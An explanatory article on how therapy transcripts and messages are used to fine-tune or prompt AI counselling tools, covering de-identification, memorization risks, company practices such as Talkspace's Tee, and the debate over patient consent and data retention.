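# Training AI models on therapy records: consent, de-identification and memorization

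## Therapy records and how models are trained on them

Companies and researchers use psychotherapy records to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots that hold supportive conversations, tools that draft therapists' paperwork, and programs that grade how closely a therapist follows a treatment method. Many of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Some developers also train the model on what real patients said or wrote to their therapists. This is controversial because patients share this information in confidence to get treatment, and because a model can retain passages from its training text.

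### From a few lines to every word

A therapy record is any stored trace of psychotherapy, and some records contain much more than others. The traditional record is the progress note, a short entry that the therapist adds to the patient's medical record after a session, covering such things as symptoms, diagnosis and treatment plan. Some therapists also keep private notes for their own use, which get special treatment under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA's privacy rule mostly treats all protected health information (health information tied to an identifiable person) alike, but HHS, the US health department, describes one exception, for "psychotherapy notes". These are a mental health professional's notes on the contents of a counselling conversation, kept apart from the medical record. With few exceptions, a provider needs the patient's authorization to disclose them.

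The definition of psychotherapy notes in the online federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 164.501 Definitions*) excludes medication, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of diagnosis, symptoms or progress. An ordinary progress note therefore doesn't count as a psychotherapy note.

Neither kind of note is close to a full account of a session. A therapist might write only a few sentences, as the psychologist Linda Michaels explained in Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court*. In text-based therapy, the messages are both the session and the record. Talkspace, a US online therapy company, stores the messages between patient and therapist word for word.

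AI note-taking can also produce a full transcript of spoken therapy. Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes a product called Berries, which records and transcribes the conversation, then drafts a clinical note that the therapist edits, discards or saves to the medical record. One therapist, who also works as a consultant for Berries, said it cut paperwork from 15 to 20 minutes per client to two. The finished note may look much like the old kind, but somebody has to decide what happens to the transcript. Berries says it deletes the audio immediately and stores the transcripts on servers in the United States. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, uses a tool named Abridge that records whole sessions, and that Kaiser says it keeps the recordings for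 no more than 14 days. Both companies say they do not train AI models on this material.

*Mind Companion* (2026) drew on 45 German therapy sessions, which averaged 72 minutes and 11,398 words. Treatments in *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026) averaged about 32 sessions. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 360,000 words for a full course of therapy, more than in most novels, and they are all about one person's life.

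*The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (Faust, Awad and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for turning speech into a usable transcript at an online clinic in California. One program converts the video's speech to text. A second separates the two voices (diarization) and timestamps each turn. A person then checks the text against the video and marks which speaker is the client. The finished transcript includes every "um" and gives the start and end time of each turn to the hundredth of a second.

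Automatic transcripts can be very accurate. Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*, checked samples by hand and found 97% and 99% of words correct with two different programs. Routine recording produces messier transcripts. Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues, in *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets*, reviewed 100 transcripts from an AI note-taking company and found problems in about a third, such as unreadable passages, unusually short files or mixed-up speakers. They also warn that automatic recording picks up hallway conversations, so such an archive may hold the words of people who were never in the session.

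### Fine-tuning, step by step

A company that wants a counselling model usually takes an existing model and trains it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts, which is called fine-tuning. Jon Cohen, Talkspace's chief executive, described the company's product to the investment bank TD Cowen (2026) as "a mental health LLM on top of other LLMs" (large language models).

The training software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software then looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and turns it into a penalty, the loss. For a passage of N tokens the usual loss is

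loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the token at position i and the sum runs over the whole passage. Naim and colleagues use the exponential of this same quantity, perplexity, to measure how surprising a transcript is to a model.

Suppose a patient says, "I haven't slept since my brother died." If the model gives "died" a probability of 2% after the first six words, that token contributes a loss of about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 50%, the contribution falls to about 0.7. To raise it, the software works out whether a small increase or decrease in each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) would lower the loss, and shifts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over many batches of text. The formula doesn't distinguish a generally useful counselling phrase from a fact about one patient's brother, so predicting either one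 better lowers the loss.

An epoch is one pass through all the training data, and developers often run several. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), a comparison of counselling models, trained a model with 8 billion weights for five epochs on Psych8k, a set of real counselling interactions that another language model had rewritten.

To train a chatbot, developers commonly split each session into pairs, each containing the dialogue so far and the counsellor's next reply. *MAGneT* (2025) reports 5,400 pairs from artificial sessions with 20 counsellor turns each, equivalent to 270 sessions. A developer can compute the loss on every token or only on the counsellor's reply. If the loss covers only the reply, the patient's words serve as context and the model gets no direct practice in producing them. This protects the patient only partly, because therapists spend much of a session repeating or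 paraphrasing what the patient said. In *Move by Move* (2026), Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues had five psychologists label therapist turns by function, and reflecting and paraphrasing was the most common function after asking questions.

Developers also choose how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning, which *Roleplaying with Structure* applied to Psych8k, adjusts all the weights. Adapter training freezes them and trains a small set of added weights, which a team can do on modest hardware. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts nearly 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, adjusts about 131,000. A variant, QLoRA, also stores the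 frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) used it to train an 8-billion-weight model on 14,597 pairs of dialogue history and reply. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that the developers of the chatbot Therabot applied QLoRA to expert-curated transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and that another team fine-tuned a chatbot named DrBot on only 7,000 lines of session transcripts.

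### Uses that leave the model unchanged

A company can also use transcripts to improve its product without training a model on them. It can read them to find the product's mistakes and then rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. SimplePractice, which sells practice software to therapists, says in its *Transcript retention FAQs* that it uses de-identified transcripts to evaluate and re-instruct its note-taking tool, but not to modify the underlying model.

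Much academic work on real sessions is of this second sort. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (*Scaling Therapy Supervision*, 2026) gave existing models 420 full transcripts and a rating scale, and asked whether the therapist had followed the treatment manual. Ong and colleagues put up to 100 labelled utterances in the prompt as examples for the model to imitate. Lalk, Targan and colleagues (*Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts*, 2025) did fine-tune a model, but they trained it on public texts labelled for emotion and only then applied it to therapy sessions.

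The distinction matters for privacy because ordinary prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing of the transcript once a request is over. But the transcript still has to reach the computer that runs the model, and research groups differ on where they allow it to go. Ong and colleagues picked a model that they could run locally because the data were confidential, while *Mind Companion* describes sending full anonymized transcripts to a commercial model through a cloud service. A passage that a developer pastes into a product's permanent prompt as an example can also appear in the product's answers. The line between prompting and training is not always clear, either. For example, Pillai and colleagues cite work that uses automatic ratings of therapy sessions as the reward signal for training therapy models.

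### Small research corpora and large company archives

Real sessions are scarce in research, mostly because of confidentiality. The patients in *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* did not give written consent to public sharing, so the 106 sessions stay with the research team. *GEMCo* (2026) uses 124 e-mail counselling conversations donated by clients, who may revoke the donation, and the researchers publish only aggregate statistics about the conversations. Academics can license a commercial collection from the publisher Alexander Street, and *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) used 1,573 sessions from it. Baldo and colleagues, who used 19 transcripts from the collection, note that licensees cannot pass them on.

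| Study | Sessions | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 77 | 6 |
| Pillai and colleagues | 420 | 67, in two trials |
| Lalk and colleagues | 553 | 124 |
| Faust and colleagues | 751 | 94 |
| *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* | 1,573 | 37 |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Six people supplied all 77 of Ong and colleagues' sessions, about 13 each, so the sessions describe each person in detail even after the researchers replaced names and places with labels such as "[HUSBAND]" and "[HOMETOWN]".

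Companies have much larger collections. Naim and colleagues studied an archive from Eleos Health, whose note-taking software had processed 22,337 sessions at 50 US treatment programmes, about 30 times as many sessions as Faust and colleagues had. Talkspace has even more data, which Cohen has put at "8 billion words, 140 million messages, 6.2 million assessments", Proof News reported. At the average session length in *Mind Companion*, 8 billion words would fill about 700,000 spoken sessions.

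*MAGneT* and *Graph2Counsel* publish their training recipes and fine-tune models on synthetic transcripts, which are dialogues that a model wrote. Talkspace used real patient interactions for Tee, the chatbot it released in June 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says Tee draws on some 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. Outsiders can study the academic models far more easily than Tee, which learned from far more real patients.

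### Four routes to exposure

A patient's words can get out of an archive directly when someone breaks into it or a litigant demands the records. In one US employment case, lawyers for a nurse practitioner's former employer subpoenaed her messages to her Talkspace therapist, according to Proof News. Talkspace says it did not produce the transcripts itself.

Removing names from records does not rule out re-identification, in which someone works out whom a de-identified record describes. SimplePractice (2026) acknowledges that life events in free text might identify a specific person, and says it screens for unique stories for this reason.

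Training creates two more ways to get information from the records, both of which use the model and need no access to the archive. One is extraction, in which a user gets the model to output passages of its training text.

A model may respond differently to text it was trained on, even if it never repeats any of it. An outsider can use that difference to judge whether a person's record was in the training set, which is called membership inference. With therapy records, membership alone can be damaging. For example, if the training data came from an addiction clinic, it reveals that the person was a patient there.

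## The main views on using therapy records

People take four main positions in the public argument over training AI on therapy records. Companies that train on the records say that removing identifying details protects patients well enough, and that people who need help get better tools in return. Others want companies to ask each patient first. Some therapists object to a company keeping the full text of a session for any purpose. Still others propose that a body acting for patients as a group should decide. Most of the people involved hold some mix of these positions.

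### Remove identifying details and use the records

Talkspace makes the fullest public case for training, starting from the fact that people already ask general chatbots about their health. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites an OpenAI report that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users asks about healthcare each week, though this covers all healthcare, not only mental health. It also cites an American Psychological Association survey in which nearly two in five psychologists had spoken with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. Jon Cohen, Talkspace's chief executive, told the Chamber that general chatbots "were never built for it" and that "people need a safe alternative". By this reasoning, a specialised chatbot should be compared with ChatGPT, which its users would otherwise be talking to, rather than with a good human therapist.

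On a call with investors in October 2025, Cohen described what he thinks goes wrong in those conversations (Talkspace, *FQ3 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts*, 2025). He said general chatbots flatter and reassure without limit, fail to challenge delusions, and lack clinical oversight and HIPAA protection. He connected these faults with press reports of injuries and deaths. Talkspace's sales page for Tee, *A private place to talk about anything, at any time*, goes further and lists "No safeguards" as a feature of general-purpose chatbots. That claim is too strong, since Cohen himself acknowledged on the call that other companies were working on the problems, though he doubted that they had everything they needed to solve them.

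Talkspace decided to build its own model. In August 2025 it expected to train the model on its own records of millions of interventions from 12 years of therapy and have clinicians refine the result, according to Behavioral Health Business' *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs* (2025). Chief executive Jon Cohen saw "at least eight or 10 major possible use cases" and did not rule out licensing the model to other organisations.

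It is unclear how much of the archive Talkspace used to train the model. On the October call Cohen first said that the company had used "hundreds of millions of anonymized therapy transcripts", and a few minutes later "hundreds of millions of tokens" from anonymized, graded transcripts. Only the second figure is plausible, since the whole archive held about 140 million messages. A token averages roughly three quarters of an English word, so the archive's 8 billion words come to nearly 11 billion tokens, and hundreds of millions of tokens would be roughly 1% to 9% of it. The 450 million "pieces of data" that the Chamber mentions may also be a token count. If so, Tee was trained on about 4% of the archive, or as many words as 30,000 spoken sessions of average length. A company that needs 4% of its archive to train a model has less reason to keep the rest for training, although it can't grade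 transcripts it has already deleted.

Cohen also reported that in tests, Talkspace's model did 50% better than general-purpose models without the extra training at identifying and responding to high-risk behaviour. He said it scored 47% higher on the cognitive therapy rating scale, which measures how skilfully someone conducts cognitive therapy, and that user satisfaction was three times that of the base model. In his prepared remarks he did not say how many conversations the test covered or who scored them. The choice of comparison is a bigger problem for the privacy debate, because the test compared a fine-tuned model with one without fine-tuning and so can't show whether real patients' words made the difference. To find out, Talkspace would have to train a second model on synthetic transcripts and compare the two.

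Tee went on sale on June 9, 2026, for adults only, at $19.99 a month after a free week. Talkspace (2026) says that Tee can identify ten kinds of mental health risk, including suicide, violence and abuse, and that licensed clinicians oversee it in real time. When Tee flags a risk, a clinician decides what to do, such as booking a therapy appointment or, in extreme cases, sending the police to check on the person. Marc Miller, who runs Talkspace's new owner, the hospital company Universal Health Services, stresses this link to human care. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Universal Health Services wants to create something new with Talkspace acquisition* (2026), he describes people's questions to ChatGPT and Claude as "totally disconnected" from any care they could be getting.

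The shortage of care strengthens the argument. An article on AI therapy products by the health journalism site ClearHealthCosts cites insurers' reluctance to pay and the trouble some people have getting to appointments. Frederic Reamer, a professor emeritus of social work interviewed by the site, thinks AI tools certainly help some people, especially those with passing problems who would otherwise have no access to care. He also thinks some conversations will go horribly wrong however well a company sets up its product. In Tom's Guide's *'Raising the standard'*, Monika Dargis, Talkspace's head of clinical operations and quality, says AI tools could also help people who are reluctant to start therapy and patients who want to talk between sessions.

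There is some evidence that specialised chatbots help. Dartmouth researchers reported an average 51% reduction in symptoms among people with depression who used their chatbot Therabot, and 31% among people with generalized anxiety. Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, released a study of 300 users whose anxiety, depression and loneliness improved, but it had no control group, so the users might have improved anyway. The Therabot result is more encouraging, but its developers used expert-curated transcripts, so it supports building specialised chatbots more than training them on a company's archive.

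SonderMind, a US company with its own network of therapists, makes the case for training on real sessions in particular. In *Toward Clinically Grounded LLMs*, Reed and Clarke (2026) explain why the company began fine-tuning its chatbot, Sonder. When Sonder entered user testing in December 2025, it was a general model with elaborate prompts and safety rules. The company found that these limited the model's worst behaviour but didn't change its default responses. Reed and Clarke worry about what they call micro-failures, small harms that an ordinary person wouldn't notice. For example, a chatbot might tell a very anxious user that their symptoms sound like a personality disorder, or warmly agree that somebody's ex is a narcissist. A good therapist knows when to stay silent, when to redirect instead of reassuring, and when the stated problem isn't the real one. Reed and Clarke argue that nobody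 can write this down as a list of rules, so the model has to learn it from examples of therapists at work.

If they are right, synthetic transcripts have an obvious weakness, because the model that writes them may show the same behaviour that the developer wants to train away. SonderMind reports, without giving figures, that fine-tuning brought its model closer to human clinicians in pacing, guided discovery and interpersonal effectiveness, and made it more likely to disagree with users. Another AI model rated the conversations, which were between Sonder and a simulated user, so the improvement may not carry over to conversations with real users.

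Companies can also use records to improve patients' existing care. Talkspace runs a program that looks for signs of suicide risk in patients' messages. Behavioral Health Business reports that the program's accuracy rose from 83% to 92% after it was retrained on newer data to keep up with changes in how people write. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because if one message in 50 signals a risk of suicide, a program that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate. Still, Talkspace says the program picked up more than 500 possible cases of elevated risk in two years among the about 40,000 teenagers in its New York City scheme. People who want a complete ban on training with patients' messages need to say whether it would cover this program.

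### What the companies say they do with sessions

In their post on "Fine-Tuning on Real Therapy Dynamics", Reed and Clarke write of SonderMind, "We don't train on transcripts." The company instead trains its model on a processed version of the session data. It first de-identifies and cleans the data, obscures details and substitutes pseudonyms. It then distills each session to its "therapeutic dynamics", meaning the structure of the exchange, the technique in use and what the therapist was trying to do. Reed and Clarke say that they throw away the specifics of a person's life before training starts.

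This approach is more cautious than training on lightly edited transcripts, and if the distillation works as Reed and Clarke describe, a model should have much less to reveal. But the material still comes from patients' sessions, so a patient who objects to any commercial use of what they said would object to this too. Reed and Clarke acknowledge that private details can leak into the model's weights if they remove too little, and that the model has nothing left to learn if they remove too much. They say memorization checks confirmed that the model had absorbed no specifics, but they don't describe the checks.

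In June 2026, SimplePractice, whose software some 250,000 therapists use, began keeping de-identified transcripts from its note-taking tool by default for new users of the tool, and therapists protested. Its spokesperson told ClearHealthCosts (2026) that "No AI system learns directly from session content" and that the company doesn't use transcripts to build clinical decision-making tools or any product designed to deliver therapy. The company also says it doesn't sell transcripts or share them with third parties. The word "directly" matters because the company does use the transcripts to rewrite the tool's prompt. It also keeps the transcripts, and in its notice to therapists, it mentions improving "other AI-powered features" as well as the note-taking tool.

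Slingshot AI's marketing is harder to interpret. Its website, as quoted by ClearHealthCosts, describes Ash as trained on a "large-scale dataset of proprietary expert data". That phrase alone doesn't establish whether Ash was trained on anyone's therapy, because it could refer to transcripts of real patients, sessions the company staged, or examples therapists wrote. Reamer has the impression that such companies start with huge collections of supposedly anonymous clinical encounters and then have therapists correct the model's answers, but he was speaking generally and from what he had read.

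Talkspace, by contrast, tells investors that it trains on patients' transcripts. It defends this by saying that the data are anonymous and, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that users had consented to share them. The Chamber also reports that some legal observers doubt whether tools like Tee fully meet HIPAA's de-identification requirements. Patients have no practical way to check any of these companies' claims.

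### Ask each patient first

Patients tell a therapist about an affair or an addiction to get treatment. People who favour opt-in say that using those words to build a product is a new purpose that needs new permission, and that removing the patient's name doesn't supply it. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone being harmed, because even if no record ever leaked, the company would still have used what the patient said for something other than treatment.

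Jeanne Pinder, the founder of ClearHealthCosts, writes that patients should know when software is recording a session and that therapists should ask them to opt in. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Proof News that therapists get a lot of training in informed consent, whereas users "just click it" when an app asks for their agreement.

Privacy advocates criticize de-identification, the main alternative to asking patients for consent. Tori Noble, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Proof News that people can "very easily" re-identify anonymized information and that HIPAA "is not enough protection". Noble was not proposing an opt-in rule, but if she is right, companies lose their best justification for not asking, which is that nobody can trace the data to a patient.

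Failing to ask can also damage the therapy. Mollie Quinn, a patient in Arkansas, told NPR that her therapist had proposed recording their session with an AI tool. Quinn wanted to look into it first, then realized that the tool was already recording. She cancelled her next appointment and found another therapist. Her complaint was about recording, not training, but it suggests how a patient might react to learning that a company had kept the session to improve its software. ClearHealthCosts quotes a Reddit commenter who had no objection to a HIPAA-compliant note-taking tool but was angry that a therapist had argued with a patient who declined it.

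At present, someone other than the patient often makes the choice. SimplePractice lets therapists decide whether it keeps transcripts for their whole practice, for one client or for one session. It gives therapists a guide for clients and a sample consent form, but patients learn about the choice only if their therapist tells them. Talkspace's patients accept a privacy policy that covers developing new products. In that policy, Talkspace advises people who are uncomfortable with how it uses information not to use the service. People who think companies should ask patients first would not count accepting this policy as being asked.

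The usual practical objection to asking for consent is that too few people would agree. The *GEMCo* collection of donated e-mail counselling, for example, has only 124 conversations. But Talkspace doesn't seem to need most of its archive. If one patient in five agreed, and those patients had written as much as the others on average, the company would have 1.6 billion words, nearly five times what it would need for a training set of 450 million tokens. Grading would reduce that surplus, since Talkspace wants only good sessions.

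A more serious difficulty is that patients with the most stigmatized problems may be the most likely to refuse, and a chatbot trained on few such cases might handle them badly. A company may also have no working address for former patients, such as someone who stopped therapy in 2014, and a strict opt-in rule would prevent it from using their messages.

### Do not keep the words

The Psychotherapy Action Network (PsiAN), an advocacy group with nearly 7,000 members, has made the most sustained case against collecting session text. Its co-founder, Linda Michaels, called Talkspace's data mining "awful" in an interview with Proof News. She said that every psychotherapist's code of ethics includes confidentiality and that the company is taking advantage of people when they are vulnerable. She fears that others could use Talkspace's word-for-word record against the patient.

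After SimplePractice changed its policy, PsiAN wrote a brief for therapists, which ClearHealthCosts quotes at length. PsiAN argues that a therapist may treat a patient's disclosures with respect, but a corporation is likely to see them as "a monetizable asset". It says researchers have shown that people can be identified from de-identified data, and that complying with HIPAA does not resolve the issue for many therapists. Although these are reasons not to keep transcripts, PsiAN does not call for a ban and leaves the decision to individual therapists. It asks them whether they are comfortable with companies using their sessions to improve commercial products, and at what point the risk to patients would outweigh the time saved on paperwork.

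The network's dispute with Talkspace began before today's chatbots existed. In 2019 Michaels and others wrote to the APA with concerns about the company's practices, including poor privacy protection. Weeks later Talkspace sued them and the network for libel, claiming that their letters had led the APA to bar the company from advertising at a major conference. A court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it didn't rule on whether the criticisms were true.

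An opponent in a lawsuit can subpoena a patient's stored therapy messages, as happened to Jennifer Kamrass. Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, lost her job at the health company AdventHealth in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She began using Talkspace, which AdventHealth provided as a benefit, and wrote to her therapist about her marriage, finances and self-esteem. She later filed a pregnancy discrimination claim, and the therapist agreed to testify on her behalf. AdventHealth's lawyers then subpoenaed her Talkspace records, including her messages with the therapist.

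The therapist told Proof News that she was shocked at how much information the lawyers had. Peter Andreone, one of Kamrass's lawyers, said the other side had "written evidence of everything discussed", which ordinary therapy would not have produced, and that they used it against Kamrass. A federal judge ruled for AdventHealth, finding that Kamrass had not sufficiently supported her claim. AdventHealth said it had ended her job because it was closing a facility for financial reasons.

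Talkspace says that it did not produce the transcripts. According to its chief legal officer, John Reilly, only Kamrass had access to the records and could disclose them at the time of the subpoena. If so, nobody took anything from the company's archive. The patient could retrieve the messages, and that was enough for the lawyers to demand them.

This danger came from storing the messages. No language model was involved, and a ban on training would not have kept the messages out of court. De-identifying a copy for research wouldn't have helped either, because the lawyers wanted the original. Deleting the messages early might have kept them out. Training matters here only indirectly, because a company that hopes to build a model has a reason to keep text it might otherwise delete.

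Reamer, who often serves as an expert witness but is not a lawyer, thinks de-identified records are also at risk. He told ClearHealthCosts that a judge could order an AI platform to disclose an exchange and reverse its de-identification. But a company can't reverse it after destroying the link between the record and the patient. SimplePractice says it decouples each transcript from the client, the clinician and the practice. If it keeps no key, a court order could not recover the names, though a reader might still recognize the patient from the story.

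Opponents of keeping transcripts can also point out that companies change their plans. In 2022 three US senators asked Talkspace whether it let companies such as Google and Facebook use patient data. Reilly replied that "all data related to their treatment is strictly used for therapeutic purposes". Cohen later said at a webinar that Talkspace had "no intention of using AI to provide care as an AI bot", a remark Behavioral Health Business repeated in August 2025. Less than a year afterwards Talkspace was selling Tee. The company can answer that Tee doesn't provide care. Cohen says it isn't therapy, and Dargis told Tom's Guide that therapy is by definition between two people. If so, Cohen kept his word, but training Tee is then harder to describe as a therapeutic purpose.

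The company that holds therapy records can also change owners. UHS, which runs 182 hospitals and 110 outpatient facilities, completed its $835 million purchase of Talkspace on August 17, 2026, according to *‘Ultimately it’s going to be a great financial decision’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Miller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the vast majority of Talkspace's patients are people whom "UHS never would have touched", but UHS now controls their messages. Nothing suggests that it plans to misuse them. Still, somebody who wrote to a Talkspace therapist in 2015 could not have known who would control the archive 11 years later, and the only sure protection against misuse by a future owner is not to keep the messages.

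Therapists also have an interest in how transcripts are used, since much of every transcript is their work. Some told ClearHealthCosts that they fear companies will use transcripts to build AI therapists. The union representing Kaiser Permanente's therapists held a one-day strike in March 2026, after Kaiser refused to promise that AI would not replace them. In Talkspace's *Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), Cohen told investors in February that the company's AI "does not replace clinicians, but rather extends their reach", and predicted that it would increase demand for human therapists by identifying millions more people who need them. Four months earlier he had proposed the same product to employers as a low-cost alternative for their staff, which could give employers that already pay for therapy a reason to pay for less of it.

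Deleting therapy transcripts and messages has drawbacks too. Therapy by text message can't work unless the platform stores each message at least until the other person reads it, and both patient and therapist may want to look back at what they wrote last month. A realistic rule would therefore limit how long the platform keeps records. SimplePractice already does this for therapists who opt out of retention, deleting the transcript when the therapist signs and locks the note or after seven days, whichever comes first. But deletion would end the retraining that Talkspace credits with improving its suicide-risk program, and nobody could review the sessions later to learn why a patient got worse.

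### Let a body acting for patients decide

A single patient can't negotiate with a company, inspect its security or judge whether a research project is worthwhile. A body acting for thousands of patients could hire people to do all of this, and could refuse access or attach conditions to it. One version of this is a data trust, whose trustees have a legal duty to the people the data describe. New York City's contract with Talkspace for teenagers' therapy gives a rough idea of what collective bargaining can achieve. After parent advocates accused Talkspace of passing teenagers' personal information to technology companies through website trackers, the company agreed to change its data collection policy with the city. The city's health department told Proof News that the use of data for any purpose other than providing the service "is prohibited". Adults who sign up on their own get no such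 term. But the city was buying a service, not acting as the teenagers' trustee, and Beth Haroules of the New York Civil Liberties Union, who supported the advocates, doubts that city officials understood what they were dealing with.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is moral, and experiments can't settle it. Someone who thinks that what patients say in confidence should never be used to build a product won't change their mind because a model passed a test for leaking training data. But much of the disagreement depends on factual questions, and the answers should influence people who hold any of these views for practical reasons.

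- Did patients know that their words might train a model, and would they have agreed if someone had asked? If most would happily have said yes, an opt-in rule would cost companies little. If most would have refused, the consent that Talkspace relies on looks much weaker.
- Can anyone remove enough from a therapy transcript to hide the patient and still leave something worth learning from? SimplePractice relies on removing the 18 kinds of identifier in HIPAA's Safe Harbor list, while Noble and PsiAN think that people can identify patients from de-identified records.
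- How often do models repeat private details from their training text? SonderMind says that its model absorbed none, but a company that trains on fuller transcripts could get a different result.
- How much do technical protections during training reduce the risk, and how much worse do they make the model? A cheap and reliable protection would weaken the case for banning training, though it would do nothing about subpoenas for the stored originals.
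- Do real sessions teach a model anything that it could not learn from other material? Synthetic transcripts are one substitute. Staged sessions are another: a company named Meomind records therapists working with actors or former patients, for a library that its users watch. If either worked as well for training, companies would have little reason to use the records of people who had come for treatment.
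- Can a company remove one person's influence from a model after training it? Permission means more if a patient can take it back. If removal is impossible in practice, the decision to train is close to permanent, and the case for asking beforehand is stronger.
- Are people better off talking to Tee than to the latest general chatbot? Talkspace's argument depends on this, and the comparison has to be repeated as general models improve. The company reported its test results in October 2025, and the general models that people use now are much more capable than the ones it tested against.
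- Could a body acting for patients find out what a company does with the data, and stop it? Without access to the company's systems and the power to refuse, its approval would mainly serve the company as an advertisement.

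## Whether patients' consent was meaningful

Informed consent is a person's free and knowing permission for something that others would have no right to do without it. Bioethicists developed the idea mainly for surgery and medical experiments. The reference article *Informed Consent* lists the seven elements of the best-known account, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The person must be competent to decide and must decide voluntarily. Someone must disclose the material facts and recommend a plan, and the person must understand both. The person must then decide in favour of the plan and authorize it.

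Whether a patient's consent is meaningful depends on five conditions. The company has to disclose that it wants to train a model on the patient's therapy records, and the patient has to understand that, be capable of deciding, and be free to refuse. The patient also has to agree to the training specifically, not only to therapy.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to understand to give valid consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other side ought to disclose. They discuss the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where in 1963 researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them the cells were cancerous. Those patients had agreed, at most, to some injection. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* says that people must at least understand what they are authorizing.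 By that fairly lenient standard, a patient needs to know that the company may use what they tell their therapist to build an AI product, but not what a token or a weight is. The company could disclose this use in one sentence on the sign-up screen.

### What Talkspace told its patients

Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025) reserves the company's right to use de-identified information "for any purpose, without your further authorization or consent", and gives "development of artificial intelligence tools" as one example. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce profile of chief executive Jon Cohen describes the data behind the company's model as interactions "that users had consented to share". The wording is the reporter's, not Cohen's. The two statements are compatible only if accepting the company's terms counts as consent to everything in them.

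Talkspace's notice informs patients poorly about AI development. The sentence on it comes last in a long list of possible data disclosures, after the entries on military authorities and subpoenas. A much longer passage on AI further down describes a tool that drafts therapists' notes, and in it Talkspace promises that OpenAI and Microsoft won't use the data to improve their products. A patient who searched the page for information about AI could easily come away reassured. The notice never mentions a chatbot that Talkspace might sell to the public.

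It also fails the condition that the purpose be specific, since "any purpose" excludes nothing. Talkspace also says it can change the notice and that changes will apply to all the information it already has. The terms that took effect in March 2025 therefore cover messages a patient sent in 2015, whatever the notice said then. According to Proof News, European Union residents can opt out of some uses of their personal data, but the privacy policy offers Americans no similar choice, although they can ask for their data to be deleted.

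Most patients probably didn't read any of this. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told NPR that extensive research shows that a signed form doesn't prove someone made an informed choice, because people scroll past it or feel pressured to agree.

Owens also worked on *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 103 New York patients who had experience of AI note-taking at medical visits. Given a brief explanation, 84 of them (82%) consented. When the explanation also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55%) did. Nearly all said it was important to their decision how the audio was used, where it was sent and who could access it.

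These patients were deciding about recording general medical visits, not about training AI on therapy records, and more than four in five had a college degree. Still, if details about recording an ordinary doctor's visit can turn away a third of those who first said yes, agreement to a clause that mentions AI development in five words is poor evidence that patients accept it. Low refusal rates are no better as evidence. Lawrence and colleagues cite a Kaiser Permanente evaluation of some 2.5 million uses of an AI note-taker, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after seeing a sign or hearing an explanation.

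University researchers don't always ask patients either. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* used licensed transcripts that someone else had already de-identified. Under US guidance, that didn't count as research on human subjects, so the project needed no ethics review. By contrast, the clinic behind *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* told all 88 patients before therapy how it would use their data and asked for written consent. Patients could decline or withdraw without affecting their treatment.

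### A setting that belongs to the therapist

SimplePractice says it uses the transcripts it keeps to refine the instructions for its note-taking tool, Note Taker, not to train a model. But refining the tool is also a purpose other than the patients' care, so it raises much the same question of consent as training would.

Since mid-June 2026, retention has been on by default for therapists who newly enable Note Taker and off for those who were already using it. SimplePractice explains that it didn't want to automatically change what existing users had signed up for. That is a good reason, but it's about therapists. A client's default depends on when their therapist first turned on the tool, so the company could keep one person's sessions and delete another's even if both started therapy in the same week and neither made a choice.

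In group practices, each therapist controls their own setting and the owner can't change it, so a clinic that promises clients it won't keep transcripts has to rely on every therapist to opt out. SimplePractice notifies therapists of the default during setup, but *Preparing to use Note Taker* makes client consent the practice's responsibility. SimplePractice's sample consent form covers the AI tools and transcript retention together, so a client who accepts the note-taking but not the retention may not realize that their therapist can switch off retention alone.

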